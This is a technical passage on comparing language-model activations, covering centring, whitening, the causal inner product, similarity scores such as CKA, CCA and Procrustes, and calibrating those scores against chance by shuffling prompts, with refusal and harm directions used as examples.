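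Scaling activations to equal length still doesn't make models comparable. With roughly 4,000 coordinates each, the variances above imply that a text typically lies about 6 from its class average in Llama, or around 60 per cent of an activation's length, and 4,000 to 5,000 in Gemma, or 10 to 13 per cent. The cosine between two texts of one class would then be about 0.6 in Llama and 0.98 or more in Gemma. These are rough estimates from rounded figures, but they show how uncentred cosines could make Gemma seem to distinguish far less between texts. Gemma's smaller spread relative to length may also explain why Sadeghi and Becker had to steer it more gently. A push of a tenth of the activation's length suited the other models, but its side effect in Gemma was about 100 times too large. Centring before dividing by length avoids the distorted cosines.

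Length can also carry information. If a mild insult has the centred activation (2, 0) and a death threat has (4, 0), dividing each by its length makes them identical.

### Before or after the normalization layer

Researchers can read the residual stream directly or after the next RMSNorm, which removes the activation's length and applies the learned gains. The next layer receives the normalized activation, so this version suits questions about what that layer can respond to. The raw stream also contains the length, which has an effect later on because adding the same update changes a longer vector's direction less.

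The gains complicate the choice, because folding them into the next weight matrix changes the cosines measured at this point but not the model's outputs. Yao and colleagues argue that a quantity isn't a property of the function a model computes if it can change while that function stays the same. By this standard, cosines taken before the gains are safer for comparing unrelated models. For two checkpoints, one can apply the base model's gains to both, so that a change in the gains isn't mistaken for a change in the residual stream.

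In attention, even the angles between key vectors can be arbitrary. Attention takes the dot product of a query vector with a key vector. If we apply an invertible map to all the queries and compensate for it in the keys, every dot product stays the same, but the cosines between keys can change. Yao and colleagues show that the rotary position encoding used in many current models limits this freedom but doesn't remove it.

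### Coordinates that dominate the cosine

Cosine adds up one contribution per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ u_i·v_i / (‖u‖‖v‖)

A few large coordinates can determine the cosine similarity between two activations. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) showed this for BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, early transformers whose activations have 768 coordinates. In XLNet's second-to-last layer, random pairs of tokens had an average cosine of 0.98, and one coordinate contributed 99.6 per cent of that average. Removing a single coordinate from the last layer almost completely changed which tokens looked similar, and cosines computed from the remaining coordinates explained only 3 per cent of the variance in the original cosines. Yet setting the dominant coordinates to zero in GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the models' predictions.

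Centring solves only part of this problem. If a coordinate is large but nearly constant, subtracting its mean removes it. If it also varies a lot, it still dominates afterwards, as happened in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Standardization therefore also divides by the standard deviation σ_i of each coordinate:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i)/σ_i

Timkey and van Schijndel compared the models' cosine similarities with human ratings of word similarity. Standardization improved the agreement in every layer except BERT's early layers.

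Current models have similar problems. Sadeghi and Becker report that mean differences in Gemma-3-12B contain a large component that neither separates the classes nor steers the model, and that lowers their cosine with every direction tested. They also took Qwen's mean difference between questions it could and couldn't answer and mapped it into Gemma's coordinates. Its cosine with Gemma's own mean difference was −0.36, which would suggest opposite meanings, but adding it to Gemma's activations still made the model say "I don't know" more often. On questions where Gemma had been wrong and unsure, the rate rose by 7 percentage points, compared with 18 for Gemma's own vector and 1 for a random one. The large component may explain the negative cosine, though they didn't test this by removing it.

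A component like this can arise by chance. Suppose a coordinate unrelated to harm has a standard deviation of 280, and a researcher averages 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The two averages will typically differ by about 280 × √(2/100), or 40, in that coordinate. If the real difference in the harm coordinate is 4, one sample of prompts might give a difference vector of (4, 40) and another (4, −40). The cosine between these vectors is −0.98, although their harm coordinates are the same.

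Standardization has its own weakness, since its effect depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a cloud of activations has variance 100 along one axis and 1 along the other. Standardizing makes both variances 1. But if the original cloud is rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates have variance 50.5, so standardizing divides them by the same number and the cloud stays as elongated as before. Standardizing can therefore make two models that differ only by a rotation stop matching.

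Removing the top principal components avoids this. Principal components are the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, and they turn with the data. If u_1 to u_D are the first D of them, the operation is

x′ = (x − μ) − Σ (u_k·(x − μ)) u_k

with the sum running from k = 1 to D. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, following a rule of thumb of one per hundred coordinates. It generally helped, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In RoBERTa, removing only one worked better, while no choice helped much in GPT-2.

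For safety comparisons, the greater danger is removing a top component that represents the concept being studied. This is likely when half the prompts are harmful and half are harmless. In the toy model, harm has variance 4 and length has variance 1, so removing the top component deletes harm and leaves only length.

### Whitening

Whitening equalizes all directions. It computes

z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ)

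where Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair. Afterwards every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) notes that any rotation of whitened data is also whitened, and that all dot products between activations stay the same. If two models differ by an invertible linear map, whitening both leaves at most a rotation or reflection between them, a fact that *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (2026) uses in its proofs. Whitening followed by a score that ignores rotation therefore ignores every invertible linear map.

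Whitening can expose a weak signal. Suppose activations vary along three directions, with standard deviations of 10 for topic, 0.1 for harm and 0.01 for noise. Harm accounts for about 0.01 per cent of the total variance before whitening and a third afterwards. But whitening amplifies noise more than harm, multiplying noise by 100 and harm by 10. With a thousand such noise directions instead of one, harm's share after whitening would be only about 0.1 per cent.

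Whitening can also correct a misleadingly good fit. In a constructed example from *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), one dominant direction gave a high R² for a model in which each concept adds its own vector, even though the data lacked that structure. After whitening, R² fell to 0.509.

A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but activations from n prompts can vary in at most n − 1 directions. With fewer prompts than coordinates, the matrix has no inverse. Whitening can still be computed by ignoring the directions without variance, but if the centred activations span all n − 1 possible directions, every pair of prompts ends up the same distance apart. Any two models then match perfectly, as they do under a measure that is invariant to all invertible linear maps.

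The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to every variance before inverting. Sadeghi and Becker did this with the within-class covariance Σ_W, which excludes the difference between the classes, and built probes from the mean difference Δμ:

w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

With λ near the average variance per coordinate, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 for truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the unadjusted mean difference. Adjusting for the covariance clearly helps to detect a concept, provided that λ keeps poorly estimated directions from dominating. But the best direction for detecting a concept wasn't the best for steering, so a gain in AUROC doesn't justify the same adjustment for every use.

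### The causal inner product

A related proposal, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), derives the geometry from the model's vocabulary. In a language model's last step, the probability of word y after text x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is a learned vector for the word. Multiplying all word vectors by an invertible matrix A and all final activations by the inverse transpose of A leaves every prediction the same. It can change the angles between word vectors, however, so training gives no reason to prefer the ordinary cosine for comparing them.

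Park and colleagues use meaning to choose among the possibilities. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product is one under which the directions of any two such concepts are perpendicular. To find one, they assume that if you draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells you nothing about its value on the other. If a causal inner product exists, one choice consistent with their theorem is

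⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

which is the ordinary dot product after whitening the word vectors. The theorem leaves d scale factors open, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without claiming a principle for doing so. A vocabulary of 32,000 words is large enough to estimate the covariance in their test model, LLaMA-2-7B.

The directions for most of the 27 concepts tested there were nearly perpendicular, while those for related concepts, such as ones about verbs, overlapped. Adding a male-to-female vector to the final activation made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but didn't change the likelihood of "King" relative to "king".

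The rule is reversed for activations. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) multiplies an activation difference by Cov(γ)^(1/2). Its algebra implies that the length of the result is the typical change in the words' scores, after subtracting the average change. The multiplication weights each difference by its effect on the next word and doesn't whiten the activations. This weighting is useful for final activations, but safety comparisons mostly use middle layers, which Park and colleagues say they don't address.

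Near-perpendicular directions are also weak evidence that the geometry is right. A follow-up by Park and coauthors, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), extended the approach to more than 900 concepts. A forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, repeated parts of that analysis with emotions and with categories of random words. Joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular instead of opposed, and so were the random categories, even with untrained word vectors. Random directions in d dimensions have cosines of around 1/√d, or 0.016 for a width of 4,096, so almost any two will look perpendicular. This doesn't explain the steering result, which depended on what the model predicted afterward.

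### What each operation can hide

A comparison between two checkpoints also depends on which statistics are used to rescale them. If training shrinks the harm coordinate from ±2 to ±0.2, standardizing each checkpoint by its own spread gives ±1 for both. Using the base model's mean and spread for both keeps the change visible.

| Operation | What it erases | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract each model's own mean | Any constant shift between the models | False sameness: a shift caused by fine-tuning disappears |
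| Subtract the base model's mean from both | What the prompts share in the base model | False difference: unrelated models seem to have shifted because their coordinates don't correspond |
| Divide by length | How strongly an activation expresses its direction | False sameness: mild and extreme cases look alike |
| Standardize each coordinate | Differences in average and spread between coordinates | False difference: rotated copies of one model stop matching |
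| Remove top principal components | The directions with the most variance | False sameness: the concept itself may be among them |
| Whiten by the covariance | All differences in variance, and all correlations | False sameness with too few prompts; false difference when amplified noise dominates |
| Whiten word vectors (causal inner product) | Correlations across the vocabulary | False difference: opposed concepts look unrelated |

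## What CKA, CCA, Procrustes and neighbour overlap measure

After centring and scaling two large activation matrices, a researcher usually wants one number for how similar they are. The common scores can disagree sharply about the same pair of models. Suppose one model's activations vary along two directions, topic with 99 per cent of the variance and harmfulness with 1 per cent. Another model has the same topic direction but an unrelated feature with equal variance in place of harmfulness. Linear CKA gives this pair 0.9999, Procrustes similarity gives 0.99 and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives 0.5. All three numbers are correct, and they differ because each score weights the two directions differently.

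X and Y are again the two models' activation matrices for the same n prompts, here with centred columns. The Frobenius norm ‖M‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M.

### Comparing tables of prompts: CKA and RSA

CKA doesn't match coordinates. It compares how each model relates the prompts to one another.

1. Compute K = XXᵀ, an n × n table that holds the dot product of every pair of prompts in one model. Compute L = YYᵀ for the other model.
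2. Multiply K and L entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is large if prompts that are close in one model are also close in the other.
3. Divide by ‖K‖_F‖L‖_F, which puts the score between 0 and 1.

The sum in step 2 equals ‖YᵀX‖_F², so the same score can be written in terms of coordinates:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

Rotating X by Q doesn't change its table, because XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The models can have different widths, since both tables are n × n. "Linear" means the tables contain ordinary dot products. Other kernels are possible, but *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that nearly everyone uses the linear one.

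Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is an older method from neuroscience that also starts from a table of prompt pairs. For each model, one lists the distances between all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of prompts, then correlates the two models' lists. With Euclidean distances, shifting, rotating or uniformly scaling a model's activations doesn't change the result. Many researchers instead use one minus the correlation between two activations as the distance. Computing this correlation involves subtracting each activation's average over its own coordinates. A rotation can change that average, and therefore the result.

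RSA and CKA also keep different parts of the table. Yamins and Nayebi show that CKA removes shifts but keeps the diagonal, which records how far each prompt lies from the mean. RSA drops the diagonal and the average of the remaining entries. The two scores are usually correlated, but they can rank models differently.

### Matching directions: CCA and SVCCA

CCA finds a weighted sum of X's coordinates and a weighted sum of Y's that correlate as strongly as possible across the prompts. It then finds another such pair, uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until the narrower model has no directions left. The computation uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors any matrix into USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular unit-length columns and S holds non-negative singular values on its diagonal.

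1. Whiten both matrices: Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), and likewise Q_Y.
2. Take the SVD of Q_YᵀQ_X. Its singular values ρ₁, ρ₂, … are the canonical correlations, each between 0 and 1.
3. Average the ρ_i, or their squares, over the width of the narrower model.

Whitening makes CCA invariant to every invertible linear map. Because CCA averages correlations over the width of the narrower representation, it equals 1 if linear combinations of Y's coordinates reproduce all of X, even when Y also represents much that X lacks.

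SVCCA reduces each matrix to its top principal components, keeping enough to explain a fixed share of the variance, often 99 per cent, and then applies CCA. It weights the components it keeps equally and ignores the rest, so a harm direction with half a per cent of the variance can disappear from the comparison. The threshold varies between studies. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) keeps 90 per cent of the variance when comparing language models, then fits as many canonical components as there are principal components in the smaller of the two sets.

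The truncation also weakens the invariance, because stretching some directions changes which components pass the threshold. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compared image networks with unevenly rescaled copies of themselves and found SVCCA scores of 0.97 to 0.99, where plain CCA gives 1.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all directions but gives more weight to the correlations of directions that account for more of X. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* calls it invariant to any invertible linear map, while *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* lists it as invariant to neither these maps nor rotations. The formula supports the second claim, because the weights depend on X's individual columns. PWCCA does equal 1 when a network is compared with an invertible linear transformation of itself, since every canonical correlation is then 1, but this doesn't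 show that it is invariant when comparing two different networks.

### Orthogonal Procrustes

Procrustes analysis rotates or reflects one set of activations to bring it as close as possible to the other. It chooses the orthogonal matrix Q that minimizes

‖X − YQ‖_F² = ‖X‖_F² + ‖Y‖_F² − 2 tr(QᵀYᵀX)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q.

1. Take the SVD YᵀX = USVᵀ.
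2. Set Q = UVᵀ. The trace then equals the sum of the singular values s₁ + s₂ + …, and no other orthogonal matrix can make it larger.
3. Divide that sum by ‖X‖_F‖Y‖_F to get a similarity between 0 and 1.

According to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), CCA amounts to solving this same problem on whitened activations.

Papers report Procrustes results in several forms. If both matrices have a Frobenius norm of 1, a similarity of 0.99 corresponds to a squared distance of 0.02, a distance of 0.14 and an angular score, 1 − (2/π)·arccos(similarity), of 0.91. The squared distance then runs from 0 to 2, as *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) notes. Without normalization, the distance means little by itself. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, two image networks had distances of 777 and 1,471, but these were 30 and 29 per cent of the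 largest possible distance for each.

Procrustes needs an extra step when the two matrices have different widths, because an orthogonal matrix is square. One option is to add columns of zeros to the narrower matrix, which leaves the distances between its prompts unchanged. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) instead projects both matrices to the same number of dimensions, which can be at most one less than the number of centred inputs. The projection discards some variance, so the paper treats the number of dimensions as an analysis choice. Later work also uses the fitted Q to move probes and steering vectors between models, but here it serves only to compute a score.

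### Neighbour overlap

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the closest pairs of prompts, while the scores above combine information from all pairs. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (Treny Ortega, 2026) computes it as follows.

1. Scale each vector to length one.
2. For each text, rank all the others by cosine and keep the closest k, here 25. A text can't be its own neighbour.
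3. Count how many of the k appear in both models' lists, divide by k, and average over texts.

When neighbours are chosen by cosine similarity, rotating all the vectors together or rescaling individual ones doesn't change the neighbour overlap score, but shifting them all can change the neighbour lists. The score also depends on k, the number of neighbours in each list, and on the number of candidates in each search, so studies should report both.

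Two models can agree on the broad layout of their embeddings without agreeing on which items are neighbours. Treny Ortega applied ten embedding models to 500,000 scientific papers and found that they arranged 26 disciplines in similar ways. But within a discipline and five-year period, two models shared on average only eight of the 25 papers closest to a given paper. Part of this contrast comes from averaging, since each discipline's position was a mean over 256 papers, which cancels much of the disagreement about single papers.

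| Score | Range | Changes it ignores | Unequal widths | Directions that dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0 to 1 | Shift, rotation, uniform scaling | No adjustment | High-variance ones, by squared variance |
| RSA (Euclidean) | −1 to 1 | Shift, rotation, uniform scaling | No adjustment | Those that contribute most to distances |
| CCA | 0 to 1 | Shift, any invertible linear map | One correlation per coordinate of the narrower model | None |
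| SVCCA | 0 to 1 | Shift, rotation, uniform scaling | One correlation per component in the smaller set | The kept components, equally |
| Procrustes similarity | 0 to 1 | Shift, rotation, uniform scaling | Zero columns or projection | High-variance ones, by variance |
| Neighbour overlap (cosine) | 0 to 1 | Rotation, rescaling of single vectors | No adjustment | Those that separate close prompts |

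### How much each direction counts

The SVD shows where the different weights come from. Let u_i be the pattern of X's i-th principal component across the prompts, scaled to length one, and λ_i its squared singular value, which is proportional to its variance. Let w_j and κ_j be the same quantities for Y. Kornblith and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, rewrite the two scores as

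CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i κ_j (u_i·w_j)² / (√Σλ_i² · √Σκ_j²)

mean squared CCA = Σ_i Σ_j (u_i·w_j)² / p

where p is the smaller width. Both add up squared overlaps between patterns, but CKA multiplies each overlap by the two variances and CCA doesn't.

Procrustes sums the singular values of YᵀX, whereas CKA sums their squares. If a pattern appears in both models with the same variance λ_i, the corresponding singular value is λ_i, so the pattern contributes λ_i² to CKA's numerator, λ_i to Procrustes's and 1 to CCA's.

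For example, in the toy model with four prompts, the harm coordinate is ±2 and the length coordinate is ±1, so λ is 16 for harm and 4 for length. Two other models each replace one coordinate with an unrelated feature of the same size.

| What the other model replaces | CKA | Procrustes | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 256/272 = 0.94 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Harm | 16/272 = 0.06 | 4/20 = 0.20 | 0.50 |

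*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the prediction on five sets of recordings from monkey brains by replacing one principal component at a time with noise of equal variance. The drop in CKA was proportional to the square of that component's variance, and the drop in Procrustes similarity was proportional to the variance itself, as the algebra predicts.

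They also started with random data and adjusted it until it scored close to 1 against a neural recording. One recording came from a brain area of a monkey that had to attend to either the color or the motion of moving dots. Data optimized for CKA approached a perfect score, but a classifier identified the monkey's task less accurately from this data than from the real recording. CKA can therefore be high even when a low-variance variable that matters to the task has been lost.

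### Why invariance to every linear map is too permissive

One argument for CCA is that its equal weighting of directions could make it safer for finding small safety-relevant ones. The SVCCA paper also argues that a similarity measure should ignore every invertible map, because the next layer's weights can compensate for one just as they can for a rotation. Kornblith and colleagues object to this invariance on two grounds.

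One is the problem with too few prompts mentioned earlier, which a short proof makes precise. Take a score s that ignores invertible maps, and suppose X and Y are square matrices of full rank, with as many coordinates as prompts. Set A = X⁻¹Y. Then XA = Y, so for any third model Z

s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z)

Every such model gets the same score against Z, whatever it represents. This also holds for models with more coordinates than prompts, even after centring.

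Collecting more prompts than coordinates resolves this objection, but not the other, that the variance along a direction carries information. Gradient descent learns from high-variance directions of its input first, and networks trained from different seeds develop similar large principal components. A score that is unchanged by every invertible linear map can't distinguish models that share only their largest components from models that share only their smallest. Both cases score 0.50 in the table.

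In their main test, Kornblith and colleagues used each score to match corresponding layers between image networks trained from different seeds. CKA succeeded 99.3 per cent of the time, while no version of CCA exceeded 15.1 per cent. In transformers, every score did reasonably well, and CCA slightly outperformed linear CKA.

These arguments justify keeping information about scale when comparing the geometry of two networks. They don't show that a direction's variance measures its importance, and a model's decision to refuse could depend on a direction with too little variance to affect CKA.

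### Scores as agreement between readouts

The scores can also be interpreted in terms of probes. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) first assigns each prompt a target value, such as +1 if it is harmful and −1 if it isn't. Let z be the list of these values.

1. Fit a linear readout of z from X, with a penalty on the size of its weights. In their formulation, the best weights are proportional to Xᵀz, so the predictions are proportional to XXᵀz = Kz.
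2. Do the same for Y, which gives predictions proportional to Lz.
3. Take the dot product of the two lists of predictions, zᵀKLz.
4. Average over random targets whose values are uncorrelated between prompts and have variance 1. The average is tr(KL), the numerator of CKA.

After normalization, CKA is the average agreement between the best readouts of the two models. Penalizing the size of the predictions instead of the weights gives mean squared CCA. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, Xᵀz is a multiple of the difference between the two class means, so CKA compares mean-difference probes. CCA compares least-squares probes, which also adjust for the covariance between coordinates.

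A high CKA therefore supports the claim that if someone fits a separate readout to each model, the two will tend to give similar outputs on these prompts. The claim has limits:

- It is an average over random targets, most of which nobody would want to predict. In the example that opened this section, CKA is 0.9999, but zᵀKLz for the harm label is exactly 0. Researchers interested in harm can compute the agreement for that label directly. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the best and worst targets.
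- Agreement isn't accuracy. Two readouts can make the same wrong predictions.
- It doesn't cover a probe fitted to one model and applied to the other, as the toy model's flipped harm axis showed.

Procrustes is stricter than CKA. Harvey and colleagues prove that if suitably normalized activations are close under Procrustes, their readouts are close on average. Models with similar average readouts can still be far apart under Procrustes if they differ slightly in many directions, because Procrustes adds up small differences that hardly affect the average readout. Cloos and colleagues found the same asymmetry in one of the monkey recordings, where a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score but not the reverse.

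Yamins and Nayebi prove that CKA guarantees a good Procrustes fit when it is close enough to 1. However, for 450 prompts whose variance is spread over the equivalent of ten equal directions, their bound ensures a squared error below 10 per cent only when CKA exceeds about 0.9999.

### Duplicated features can drive CKA towards zero

A low CKA is even harder to interpret. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi construct two networks that compute exactly the same function from two uncorrelated features. One network has M copies of feature 1 and a single copy of feature 2, and the other has the reverse. Each divides the outgoing weight of the duplicated feature by M, so the next layer receives the same total. M copies multiply a feature's variance by M, and the score becomes

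CKA = 2M / (M² + 1)

The same example gives a Procrustes similarity of 2√M/(M + 1). CCA stays at 1, since an invertible map connects the two networks.

| Copies M | CKA | Procrustes | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Trained networks are unlikely to duplicate features in such a perfectly opposed way, but the same result can occur without literal copies if one model represents a feature with larger numbers and reads it with smaller weights. Noise has a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations reduces CKA to at most roughly √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions in the original representation and n is the number of inputs. With 10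 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this bound is about 0.1.

A low CKA is a false difference if the question is whether two models use the same features or compute the same function. If the question is about geometry, the low score is correct, because the distances between prompts have changed. Yamins and Nayebi propose a corrected CKA that weights each distinct feature equally. For the networks they study, it equals 1 whenever adjacent layers match exactly up to a linear map. Computing it requires knowing a network's minimal set of features, which nobody has for a large language model.

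### Matching geometry with different units

All these scores treat each input as a point whose coordinates are the activations of the network's units. We can also treat each unit as a point whose coordinates are its responses to each input. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, call these the decoding and encoding views, and show that two networks can match in one view and differ in the other.

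Researchers trained small image networks to recognize handwritten digits, using 20 random seeds for ordinary training and 20 for training with an extra loss that pushed hidden units to specialize in single digits. Accuracy stayed near 98.5 per cent. They compared both groups with the ordinary networks. Average CKA was 0.976 for both groups, RSA was 0.958 for the ordinary group and 0.961 for the specialized one, and a Procrustes score was 0.950 and 0.941 respectively. A measure of how the units were arranged changed much more, falling from 0.96 to 0.50. On heavily blurred digits, accuracy was 31.8 per cent for the ordinary group and 28.2 per cent for the specialized one.

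Bertram and colleagues found that RSA and CKA stayed near their maximum in recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, even with only a random 5 per cent of the neurons kept. So a near-perfect score can be weak evidence about what most units do.

A high similarity score therefore doesn't show that two models share an internal mechanism. Two checkpoints with a CKA of 0.98 may carry out refusal through different units, and a list of important hidden units from one may be useless in the other. This limitation is partly deliberate. Rotation mixes units, so a score designed to ignore rotation can't detect whether individual units specialize. This matters little in the residual stream but more in a transformer's hidden units, whose coordinates aren't arbitrary. The experiments didn't include language models, so it is unknown how often fine-tuning reorganizes units in this way.

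### Choosing a score for the question

CKA and Procrustes are the natural choices for measuring shared overall geometry, and it helps to report both. If CKA is high and Procrustes similarity is clearly lower, the models' representations match along their highest-variance directions and differ along lower-variance ones. Studies of a narrow concept such as refusal should give more weight to Procrustes or measure that concept's direction separately.

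Whether two representations share decodable information depends on what counts as decodable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives a strict definition for information of any kind, under which two representations are equivalent if neither adds information about the input once the other is known. Kornblith and colleagues consider mutual information unhelpful for comparing representations because it is unchanged by any invertible transformation, however complicated. A representation could encode harmfulness in a form that no practical probe can read and still contain all the information about it. Restricting the question to linear readouts leads to CCA, if there are many more prompts than coordinates. With fewer prompts, a regularized score such as *GULP* (2022) is safer. It penalizes both the predictions and the weights, and changing its constant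 moves it between CCA-like and CKA-like behavior. If only one label matters, it is better to compare the two models' readouts for that label and check that both are accurate.

Neighbour overlap suits questions about individual prompts. For example, a safety team might investigate each suspicious prompt by retrieving the 25 most similar past attacks. Before switching to a new model's activations, the team needs to know how many of those 25 would change. Neighbour overlap gives that number, unlike CKA or Procrustes.

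## Testing a similarity score against chance and known changes

Two matrices of random numbers can have a CKA of 0.8, a score that looks like strong agreement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that scores between unrelated representations rise with the width of the models, and that searching more layers for the best match raises them further. To interpret a score, a researcher needs to know what it would be if the models had nothing in common, and how far it falls after a change of known size.

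### The score of two unrelated models

Suppose X and Y each contain independent random numbers for n prompts and d coordinates, with equal variance in every direction. Nothing connects a prompt's row in X with its row in Y, yet linear CKA is about

CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

This is the equal-width case of a formula that Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe give in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. The bias comes from the diagonals of the two tables that CKA compares, which hold the dot products between prompts' activations. With many coordinates, every activation has a squared length of about d, and any two activations are nearly at right angles. Both tables therefore have large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and CKA counts the shared diagonal as agreement. The formula follows because the diagonal contributes nd² to both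 the numerator and the denominator, while the other entries add about n²d to the denominator only.

Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. If each model's k neighbours are random draws from the other n − 1 prompts, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), regardless of width.

| Prompts | Chance CKA, width 4,096 | Chance neighbour overlap, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0.90 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.010 |
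| 4,096 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| 40,960 | 0.09 | 0.0002 |

A neighbour score that looks low can be strong evidence of similarity. The embedding models that Treny Ortega compared shared eight of 25 neighbours on average, in groups of at least 2,165 papers. Random lists of 25 would share at most 0.3 papers on average.

Real activations seldom vary equally in all directions. The participation ratio measures their effective dimension:

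D = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

where λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal component. D equals d if all variances are equal and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, note that it is usually far smaller than the width. Repeating the calculation with unequal variances replaces d by D, so two unrelated models with an effective dimension of 50 would score about 0.05 on 1,000 prompts, not 0.80. Whitening makes the variances equal again and brings back the high baseline. The chance score therefore depends on the models and the preprocessing, and it is safer to measure it than to calculate it from the width.

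Width also inflates similarity scores between partly related representations. Gröger and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the representations get wider. In their construction, two models with a true CKA of 0.25 and a width of 4,096 would score about 0.85 on 1,000 prompts.

### Searching for the best pair of layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each offer 1,024 pairs. Gröger and colleagues bound the expected maximum between unrelated models by

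μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ is the average chance score, σ describes how much chance scores vary, M is the number of pairs and C is a constant. In their simulations with random layers, the highest CKA was larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

How much layer search inflates the chance score depends on σ, and the inflation is largest for small prompt sets. In the example with 1,000 prompts and 4,096 equally strong directions, σ is only about 0.0003, so the best of 1,024 pairs scores about 0.001 above the 0.80 that comes from width. With 50 prompts and ten equally strong directions, the average chance score is 0.17, but the best of 1,024 independent pairs would score roughly 0.25. The gain in a real model is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

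### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level by giving every prompt the wrong partner. This works for any similarity score.

1. Compute the score s for the correctly paired matrices.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, leave X alone, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times. They recommend at least 200.
3. Put the observed score and the K shuffled scores in order. For a 5 per cent significance level and K = 200, take the 191st of the 201 values, counting from the lowest, as the threshold τ.
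4. Compute p = (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s) / (K + 1).
5. Rescale the observed score to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and set it to zero if it is negative.

In the example where width inflated a true CKA of 0.25 to 0.85, the threshold is about 0.80. The rescaled score is (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25, which matches the true value.

If the study reports the best pair of layers, the search for that pair has to be repeated for each shuffle. Each round applies one shuffle to all layers of the second model, recomputes the similarity score for every pair and keeps the highest. The threshold is set from these highest scores. Testing each pair separately wouldn't be enough, because about 51 of 1,024 unrelated pairs would pass a 5 per cent test by chance.

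The procedure takes little compute for CKA and neighbour overlap, since shuffling only relabels tables already computed. On a single older graphics card, 200 shuffles for one pair of layers took 20 milliseconds for CKA and 52 for neighbour overlap. CCA and Procrustes, however, need a new matrix decomposition for every shuffle.

Free shuffling assumes that the prompts are interchangeable, which fails if they come in groups. Suppose the harmful prompts come from one dataset and the harmless ones from another. Any two models that separate the datasets will score higher than they would under free shuffling, even if their representations have nothing else in common. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling within groups instead. Here that would mean exchanging harmful prompts only with other harmful ones, which tests whether the representations share any structure beyond the split between datasets.

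### Debiased CKA

CKA has its own correction, which removes the diagonal directly. Let K° and L° be the two tables of dot products with zeros on the diagonal, and let **1** be a column of n ones. The corrected numerator is

[ tr(K°L°) + (**1**ᵀK°**1**)(**1**ᵀL°**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀK°L°**1**) / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

The last two terms apply the centring without reintroducing the diagonal. Debiased CKA uses this expression between the two models in the numerator and between each model and itself in the denominator. It can be slightly negative, and it averages zero for unrelated data.

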